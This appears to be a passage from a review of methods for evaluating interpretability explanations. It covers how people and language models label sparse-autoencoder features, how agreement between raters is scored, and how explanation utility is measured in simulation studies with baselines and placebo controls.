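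Paulo and Belrose chose the intruder task because it doesn't require anyone to write a description. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating passages from others, even if that meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase. This seems right as a definition of clarity, since people recognise many things they can't easily put into words, such as a writer's style. But using the feature in a circuit diagram still requires a label, and the intruder task can't check whether a label fits the feature.

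*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested labels by having three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features. For each feature, they used the description to choose which of two texts on similar subjects activated it. Annotators chose correctly more often with descriptions from the paper's proposed method than with those from other methods. A wrong choice could still result from an unclear feature rather than a poor description. Researchers could distinguish these causes by giving people both this task and the intruder task for the same features. If people find the intruder easily but can't use the description, the description is probably at fault.

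### Fitting every top example and still being wrong

Imagine a feature that is active on the names of capital cities. In a sample of 1,000 passages, it is active on 100. The 20 strongest examples all happen to mention Paris, Rome or Madrid. Three raters look at those 20 and write three descriptions:

| Description | Fits, feature active | Fits, feature inactive | Doesn't fit, feature active | Doesn't fit, feature inactive |
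|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place names" | 100 | 200 | 0 | 700 |
| "European capitals" | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 |
| "Capital cities" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

All three descriptions fit each of the 20 examples. But "place names" is too broad, because the feature is inactive on two thirds of the passages that description fits. "European capitals" is too narrow, because it misses 60 of the 100 passages that activate the feature, such as those about Lima or Nairobi.

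More top examples of the same kind wouldn't expose either mistake. To reject "place names", a rater needs passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature, such as ones about villages and rivers. *SAEExplainer* uses similar texts for this purpose. They are a stricter test than random texts, which are often unrelated to the description. To reject "European capitals", a rater needs passages that activate the feature more weakly, which researchers can easily supply by sampling across the whole activation range.

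In the intruder task, accuracy on the most interpretable features stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenths, so their weak activations followed a recognisable pattern too. For some other features, weak activations may be mostly noise, which would support using the narrow description.

A feature's weak activations don't always follow the same pattern as its strong ones. Paulo and Belrose also gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, sets of five passages that all activated the same feature, where the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the model picked out the intruder 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If most features were simply on or off and had a single meaning, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would have had to guess. Some of the difference may be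 a matter of degree, as when a feature responds more strongly to angrier text, but a rater who sees only the strongest examples can't tell whether it is.

### Diagnosing 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built a tool, DECODE, that asks experts about clarity and fit separately. They tested it on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, an expert can see activating examples from four bands of activation strength, descriptions by three language models, and automated scores for those descriptions. The tool also groups phrases on which the descriptions agree. The work has three stages:

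1. **Compare similar features.** The expert looks at two features whose directions are close together and decides whether they divide a concept in a sensible way.
2. **Check the descriptions.** The expert looks for a pattern in the examples and decides whether the descriptions capture it.
3. **Find the fault.** If they don't, the expert decides whether the descriptions missed a pattern in the form of the words, missed one in the context, or had no pattern to find.

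No expert could inspect every feature this way, so a classifier learns from the expert's labels and extends them to the rest. The tool first suggests typical cases for the expert to label, then cases where the classifier is unsure, and finally cases where it is confident but other classifiers disagree. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the task. They gave a final category by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and the classifiers did the rest:

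| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The descriptions capture the pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions miss a pattern in the form of the words | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions miss a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
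| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

One pair of features shows why the first stage is necessary. The first feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and its neighbour was active only on "state". Each looked clear alone, and the descriptions matched the examples. Comparing the two showed that the first feature covered apparently every "sta" word except "state", and the first expert judged the division arbitrary. Activating examples could not have revealed the exception, because they include only texts on which the feature is active. The third expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature is active on it, which would allow a direct check.

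All three experts attributed far more failures to unclear features than to bad descriptions. If they are right, better descriptions would fix only a small share of the failures, and researchers should work on the SAE. The labels they assigned by hand support this, with two to four times as many noisy features as badly described ones. But the tool deliberately sends experts difficult cases, so these proportions may not hold for the whole SAE.

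The totals in the table are less reliable than the hand labels. Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently, and the researcher then chose each final label after reading the model's reasons. The team scored the experts' hand labels and the classifiers' labels against this set using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight. The hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set consists mostly of difficult cases, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary features, but their labels for individual features are unreliable.

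Each expert's hand labels and classifier labels together scored about 0.4, only slightly above the 0.36 Kim and colleagues got by applying fixed thresholds to automated scores. The thresholds caught only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts caught 67 to 87% but recognised fewer of the well-explained features than the thresholds did.

Pooling all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing classifier labels with hand labels, and majority voting added little. Every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert, so the pooled score measures human judgement on those 233 features. It doesn't measure how accurate the pooled labels are for the thousands of features nobody inspected.

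Agreement between the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how readily they called a feature well explained and not noisy, so they often disagreed about whether there was a pattern at all. The numbers of hand labels imply that any two experts labelled only 16 to 25 of the same features. If the kappas come from those features, they are very imprecise. The third expert also remarked that patterns in word form were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Marks and colleagues had noticed their raters making the same mistake.

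The order in which an expert looked at the evidence also affected the verdicts. The second expert read the language models' descriptions before the examples. For one feature, the descriptions shared the idea of "missing", so the expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and decided the descriptions needed revision. The expert looked more closely in the third stage, found the idea in other wording, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. The same expert reversed two more verdicts in this way.

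The other two experts, who looked for a pattern in the examples first, made no such reversals. One of them still found the descriptions useful when no pattern was clear from the examples alone, because the descriptions provided an idea to test. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the examples first and the descriptions afterwards. Three reversals by one expert are weak evidence for that advice, but a study can follow it with almost no extra work.

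## Labelling features in free text and scoring the labels

In a free-text labelling task, each rater has to find the pattern and put it into words without first reading a description. This avoids the risk that raters will look for whatever the description mentions, but it makes scoring harder because two people who notice the same pattern will often word it differently.

### Collecting the labels

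*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) comes with MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of about 60,000 human labels for 20,000 neurons in seven image networks.

For each neuron, the researchers chose the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was most active. Researchers usually choose the images with the strongest activations, but these can leave out part of what a feature responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, generated images that activated one feature of an image model to different degrees. The images that activated it weakly had green surfaces and line markings, like a tennis court, while those that activated it most strongly consistently contained a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the second group would probably label the feature "tennis balls". Researchers also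 need to hold back some examples from the person writing the label so that they can test it fairly.

The MILANNOTATIONS instruction began, "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." Annotators also read that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. One neuron got the labels "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". The annotators had followed the instruction, but none of them wrote what plaid shirts and trees have in common. Asking them to name the common pattern, and to list separate things only if there wasn't one, might have produced more useful labels.

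Three crowdworkers labelled each neuron. To qualify, they had to choose the best description for each of two neurons from another network. Raters in studies like this need to work without seeing each other's labels. Otherwise, their labels may agree only because one rater copied another.

Some features have no pattern to describe, and a rater who has to label them anyway will write something arbitrary. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model reads the sentences that most activate a feature, for example the top ten, and marks the feature "Unlabelable" if they share no clear pattern. Human raters need the same option, and researchers need to score it separately. They can calculate kappa for whether the raters found a pattern, then compare the labels only where both raters found one. If researchers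 counted two answers of "no clear meaning" as identical labels, a study of meaningless features could appear to have perfect agreement.

A space for notes is also useful, because annotators can record qualifications there that a short label leaves out. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 SAE features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The labels averaged three words. The annotators had added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contained a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

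### How far the MILANNOTATIONS labels agreed

The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and combines these similarities into one score, so two labels can score well even if they have no words in common.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet (mostly objects) | Trained on Places365 (scenes) |
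|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early image classifier | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, a much deeper classifier | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN, an image generator | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO, trained without labelled images | 0.23 | – |

The paper's explanation is that some networks have clearer examples than others. That may be true, but the scores alone can't establish it, because they also depend on how varied the annotators' vocabulary was.

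The researchers used the labels to train MILAN, a program that labels neurons automatically. On the four AlexNet and ResNet152 networks, it scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human labels, higher than the human labels scored against each other. MILAN could have scored higher without describing the neurons better than people did, because a label made of typical words can be fairly close to three human labels that are far from one another. The two sets of scores also may not be comparable, since a comparison with several human labels may count only the closest one.

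### Four ways to score three labels

Suppose three raters look at the same activating examples and write "months", "dates" and "words in calendar entries".

The simplest way to compare labels is to count the words they share. These labels have none in common, so every pair scores zero. Yet "words in calendar entries" and "words in legal contracts" share half their words even though they describe different things.

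Embedding similarity turns each label into a vector and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Labels with related meanings get higher scores, so "months" and "dates" would probably score well. But "months" and "weekdays" would probably score well too, although they describe different features.

A third method is to ask a judge, either a person or a language model, whether two labels mean the same thing. The answer depends on the wording of the question. A judge asked whether the labels are interchangeable would reject all three pairs, while one asked whether they concern the same subject might accept them all.

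In the fourth method, someone reads only the label and predicts which new passages activate the feature. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated both the explaining and the predicting for 30 SAE features, and each made 450 predictions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes an earlier, automated version from 2023, in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model then used each label to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill rather than the label's quality. Human predictions have a similar weakness, since a careless reader can make a good label look bad.

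To see how the methods differ, suppose readers use the three labels to make predictions about 20 new passages:

| Passages | Number | "months" | "dates" | "words in calendar entries" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month in a calendar entry ("14 March: dentist") | 2 | active | active | active |
| Month in a date elsewhere ("born on 3 May 1960") | 4 | active | active | inactive |
| Month alone ("it rained all April") | 4 | active | inactive | inactive |
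| Date in figures ("invoice issued 12/05/2020") | 3 | inactive | active | inactive |
| Calendar entry without a date ("Tuesday 9:30: dentist") | 3 | inactive | inactive | active |
| None of these | 4 | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Suppose also that the embedding similarity is 0.7 for "months" and "dates", 0.6 for "dates" and "words in calendar entries", and 0.5 for the remaining pair, and that the judge accepts only "months" and "dates" as the same. The scores are then:

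| Label | Words shared with the others | Average similarity to the others | Labels judged the same | Correct predictions if the feature detects month names | Correct predictions if it detects calendar entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "months" | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| "dates" | 0 | 0.65 | 1 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| "words in calendar entries" | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

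Word overlap can't distinguish between the three labels. Embedding similarity is highest for "dates", because its meaning lies between the other two. By the judge's verdicts, "words in calendar entries" differs from the other two. The prediction score is highest for "months" if the feature detects month names, but the order reverses if it detects calendar entries. The other scores are the same in both cases because they use only the labels, so they measure whether raters agree, not whether a label is right.

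The scores also depend on the choice of passages. If the researchers had left out the seven passages with a month alone or a date in figures, the labels "months" and "dates" would have led to identical predictions.

### Why raw similarity needs a baseline

An average similarity of 0.6 means little until researchers know how similar labels are when they describe different features. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, has the same problem with raw scores, which fall in a narrow range. Its solution is to calculate the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences and rescale:

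rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

If random sentences average 0.85, a raw BERTScore of 0.88 becomes 0.2 after rescaling. The MILANNOTATIONS scores are probably rescaled, because raw BERTScores for English are usually much higher than 0.2.

Random sentences are a poor baseline for labels because labels are short phrases that often reuse words such as "objects" and "animals". The labels of two unrelated neurons are therefore likely to be more alike than two random sentences. A better baseline is the similarity between labels that raters in the same study wrote for different features.

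*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) applies this idea to translations and other complex answers. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o ÷ D_e, and calculates D_e from the distances between answers about different items. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the three labels in the example have a D_o of 0.4. If labels of unrelated features have an average similarity of 0.2, D_e is 0.8 and alpha is 0.5. Raising that average to 0.5 lowers D_e to 0.5 and alpha to 0.2.

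A baseline of this kind might change the comparison between networks in MILANNOTATIONS. Agreement was highest for AlexNet trained on Places365, where adjectives made up 18 to 27% of the words in the labels, depending on the layer. It was lowest for ResNet152 trained on the same images, where adjectives made up 6 to 11%. If many AlexNet labels resemble "red objects", even labels of unrelated neurons will be fairly similar, so some of AlexNet's higher agreement may be due to chance.

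Braylan and colleagues also found that alpha can be misleading for free text. It compares only average distances, so it can be low even when nearly all answers about the same item are closer than answers about different items usually are. They propose a measure called σ (sigma), the share of same-item distances so small that fewer than 5% of different-item distances are smaller.

They tested both measures on Japanese sentences that crowdworkers had translated into English, using several ways to calculate distance:

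| Distance based on | Alpha | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of character changes needed | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Overlapping words and phrases (GLEU) | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Alpha is higher when translations are compared by character changes than by GLEU, although character changes are a cruder measure. σ puts the three in the expected order. Braylan and colleagues recommend choosing the distance that best separates same-item pairs from different-item pairs, then reporting σ for that distance.

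Both measures depend on which features the study includes. "Plural nouns" described 101 of the 722 features in the labels that McCann reanalysed. When different features often have the same label, even good agreement can look little better than chance, much as kappa falls when one answer is very common.

### The spread of labels in a blinded study

Zhou and colleagues used free-text labels to compare three ways of generating images that activate a feature. MACO adjusts an image's pixels, DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt given to an image generator, and EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, uses the feature's activation to guide an image generator directly. They generated images for 100 features of DINOv3, an image model.

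Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. Each wrote a short description of the shared concept and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers turned the descriptions into vectors with CLIP and calculated their variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity ratings. Low variance means the raters wrote similar descriptions.

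| Method | Clarity, people | Clarity, GPT-5.4 | Clarity, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average clarity, but by very different margins. One person's averages were 3.57 for EnergyDPS and 1.02 for MACO, and another's were 2.90 and 2.77. The four people's individual averages also don't match the combined figures in the table. Together they give 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which reverses the table's order for the two older methods.

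The variances are harder to interpret. Without the variance for descriptions of different features as a comparison, we can't tell whether 0.251 is close agreement. The calculation also combines people with AI models, so it doesn't separate agreement among the people from agreement between the two models. Because unclear cases count for less, it understates disagreement about whether there is a pattern. The clarity ratings are better evidence for the new method, since the difference in variance between EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer is small.

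### Labels at different levels of generality

Three MILANNOTATIONS annotators labelled one neuron "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Snakes, chains and poles are all long and thin, so the annotators may have noticed the same pattern and described it at different levels of generality. But the labels have no important words in common, and a judge might decide that no two of them match.

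A judge can record that one label is broader than another if the choices include "broader" and "narrower" as well as "same" and "different". The judge's choice doesn't show which label fits the neuron best. To find out, researchers could show the network pictures of ropes and pencils, which fit "long, thin objects" but not "brown snakes". If the neuron is inactive on them, the broad label is wrong, however well it covers the original images.

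The labels in McCann's reanalysis tend to be general. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82% of features share a label with at least one other feature. The notes for features labelled "plural nouns" include qualifications such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", so at least some of these features differ in ways that the label omits.

McCann concludes that a label can predict a feature's activity well and still fail to identify the feature. He suggests testing each label on pairs of passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. A reader given only the label has to choose the passage that activates the labelled feature. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the reader will be right about half the time.

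This test is useful when researchers need to tell features apart. McCann's alternative takes less work and divides a label's score by the number of features that share the label, but it seems too harsh. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from two language models and 18 layers, and Marks and colleagues had been studying grammatical agreement, so many of these features may detect plural nouns. Dividing by 101 would penalise a correct label because other features also detect plural nouns.

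### A feature labelled "cryptographic keys"

A label can be accurate on the texts used to write it and still mislead in a different setting. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed the IOI task, which requires completing a sentence with the right name. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. The feature with the largest difference was active in 42 of the failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. A language model had labelled it "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", and the label had an automated score of 96 out of 100.

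The prompts were about everyday objects, and the feature was active almost exclusively on the 45 prompts in which one person gives another "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. Anyone who read only the label might wrongly conclude that something about encryption disrupts the task.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the feature was causing the failures, so they switched it off. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. They also generated new sets of prompts. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in all five sets, but this feature had the largest difference in only one. So the link between the word "keys" and failure is reliable, but the explanation based on this feature is not. They acknowledge that several features acting together, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

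The scoring may offer a much simpler explanation. It counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, and "the keys to" often continues with "the house" or "the car". This might also help explain why the failure rate was 20%, when GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in under 1% of the IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues used in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

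The label may be too narrow. The words the feature promotes most include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding", which Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate with cryptography. The words also complete "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding", which suggests that the feature responds to the word "key" in general. Researchers could test this with sentences about house keys and sentences about encryption that don't contain "key". Before using a label to explain behaviour on a new task, they also need to check what activates the feature in that task's prompts.

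### Features defined by their effect on output

A label based on activating examples can miss what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. A rater who saw those sentences might reasonably label it "business competition". But amplifying the feature makes the model produce more text about war. Together, the activating sentences and the amplified output suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

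Raters can sometimes guess a feature's effect from the words that follow the highlighted ones. If the next word is always a capital city, the feature may be helping the model name one. The guess still needs checking, because a feature can be active just before a word without making that word more likely.

To test whether labels capture a feature's effects on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated three sets of texts, one with the labelled feature amplified and two with other features amplified. A language model was given the label and asked to choose the set that matched it, a task people could also do. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the choice was correct 49% of the time with labels based on activating examples and 55 to 56% of the time with labels based on the words the feature promotes. Labels based on promoted words were generally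 worse at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

*From Input to Output* compares descriptions of inputs and effects for 215 features where both descriptions were well supported. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the features. For 64%, they expressed different but related concepts. One such feature is active on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For the other 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these features is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

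The researchers classified the features with the help of a language model. The boundary between "same" and "related" is uncertain. For example, construction materials and words such as "mortar" and "limestone" count as the same concept, but legal citations and words such as "statutes" and "enacted" count as related concepts. The difference may again be partly one of generality.

If one rater sees the inputs and writes "tourism", and another sees the outputs and writes "holiday destinations", both can be right, but the difference would lower their similarity score. It is better to collect separate input and output labels. Researchers can test the input label by having someone predict which passages activate the feature, and the output label by having someone pick out the text the model wrote while the feature was amplified.

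## Predicting a model's answers from an explanation

In a simulation task, people use an explanation to predict the output of a whole model, not just the activity of one feature. The task has two forms. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

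In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both forms with a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. In the counterfactual test, participants had to predict its label for an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it labelled negative. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to think of a change, but Hase and Bansal supplied it themselves because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers.

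The usual measure of how much an explanation helps is its utility:

explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 60% of a model's outputs correctly without an explanation and 70% with it, the explanation's utility is 10 percentage points. Utility is negative when an explanation misleads people, and it can't be large when they already predict well without one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a normalised version meant to stay informative as models become more capable.

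### What a fair comparison needs

The explanation must not reveal the answer people are asked to predict. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input, and its explanations usually include the model's predicted output, so a reader can repeat that output without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations covered. In their own forward test, people saw explanations for one set of inputs and predicted the model's outputs for another.

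Leaks can be less obvious. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In some tests they replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the predictors couldn't just do the classification themselves. An explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" beat every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberate leak like this in any test with hidden class names, to see how much of a method's score a leak could account for.

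Researchers also have to account for how well people can predict a model's answers without using the explanations. Hase and Bansal's film review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer for each review in a random sample would match the classifier about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for the forward test, which lowers that person's score to 50%.

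On several datasets balanced so that half of the classifier's outputs were right, Poché and colleagues' predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the class names. Even a predictor that matched every right output would need to match 40% of the errors to reach 70%. The predictors probably matched errors because the same texts confused both them and the classifier. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy without explanations rather than assume it is 50%.

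People should also have to answer every question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) let a language model decline to predict and counted each refusal as an error. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 81% with explanations, but the share of questions it answered also rose, from 57% to 91%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. The study's human participants had to choose an answer each time.

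Finally, an explanation may help only because people spend longer on the question or try harder. A *placebo explanation* controls for this. It looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, such as "The model chose this answer because it was the best one." If the real explanation helps more than the placebo, the difference is probably due to its content.

### Five methods in one experiment

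Hase and Bansal were the first to combine separate test inputs, a baseline without explanations, balancing and compulsory answers. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the film reviews, they used census records, from which a second classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

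- **LIME** lists the words or facts that most influenced the output, with a weight for each.
- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as a few words whose presence almost guarantees the same output.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits that ends with the opposite output.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar of a set of stored examples, and the words or facts that make it similar.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

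In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both classifiers.

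| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's 11.3 points on income records and the prototype method's 9.5 points in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because the 95% interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points, and with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The intervals for the other methods are just as wide, so the experiment doesn't show that those methods are useless.

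Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the same material twice. A group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. Practice probably didn't help much, since several methods produced no improvement.

Anchor's rule for the original "bittersweet" sentence was that containing this word was enough to produce a positive label. The edit removed the word, so the rule no longer applied, and participants could not use it to predict the new label because it did not tell them what the label depended on.

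### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations of income records averaged 5.1, one of the highest ratings, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Prototype explanations got the lowest rating on the same records, although they did best in the counterfactual test. LIME's rating did match its usefulness on income records, where it was rated highest and also helped most.

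Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation more highly made better predictions. For income records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A small link is possible, but ratings are clearly a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

Hong and Roth found a similar gap with explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and yes-or-no questions that take some background knowledge. Their 28 participants, all student volunteers, saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Each time, they also rated how confident they were that they could work out the model's answer.

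| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.614 | 0.634 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The utility is therefore 0.02, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If participants changed their predictions on more than about 60 questions, chance alone could easily produce a net gain of this size. Participants' confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale.

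The result also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. When they added background facts to the original question, explanations raised participants' accuracy from 0.76 to 0.82. When they changed one of its assumptions, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead…", accuracy rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 with explanations. Both figures are below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so participants were systematically wrong about how GPT-4 would handle a changed assumption, and its explanations did little to correct them.

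Participants' comments suggest why confidence and accuracy diverged. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, people abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

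In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured how well people felt they could predict a system separately from how well they actually could. Their 200 participants studied 20 outputs of a simple classifier that adds up positive and negative scores for the words in a sentence. Some saw the importance of each word as a heatmap, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. The heatmaps made the system feel more predictable than the bar charts, but the format had no detectable effect on how many outputs people predicted correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people made more mistakes but didn't feel any less able to predict the system.

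The simple correlation between how well people felt able to predict the model's answers and how accurate they were was only 0.05. A more flexible analysis that accounted for other factors, such as trust, found that people who felt better able to predict were somewhat more accurate. Schuff and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire is closer to the skill being tested than a general rating of an explanation is. The questionnaire would still have missed the effect of the noise.

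### Real explanations against placebos

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with placebos and with no explanation in an experiment with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles. After a wrong move, they all saw the move a chess program recommended. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third also saw an explanation they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five new puzzles without help. They scored higher if they solved a puzzle in fewer moves and less time.

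| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

On the test, the group with real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. The content of the explanations therefore seems to have mattered, but the results don't establish that giving people explanations is better than giving them none. During practice, the placebo group significantly outscored the group with no explanations. Researchers who measured only practice scores, without a placebo group, might have credited real explanations with an effect that placebo explanations can also produce.

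Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in satisfaction or in ratings of how well the program explained its moves. They had expected placebos to leave people more satisfied than no explanation, in line with an earlier study of a nutrition app in which placebos increased trust. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

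The test results come from 208 attempts by 70 people, after the researchers excluded attempts that were unfinished or had many mistakes. They excluded a similar share from each group, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any group. A bigger limitation is that the program's preferred move was also the right move. A strong chess player could have found it without knowing anything about the program, so the experiment measures how well explanations teach chess more than how well they explain a model.

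### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which general knowledge was useless. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would assign each to class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak to every class A line and a valley to every class B line, but the lines also had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but participants still had to see whether that part contained a peak or a valley.

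The researchers used a rule they had written instead of a real AI, so they knew which part of each line mattered and could shift the heatmap by a set amount. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness, which is the share of the highlighted area that covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
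|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

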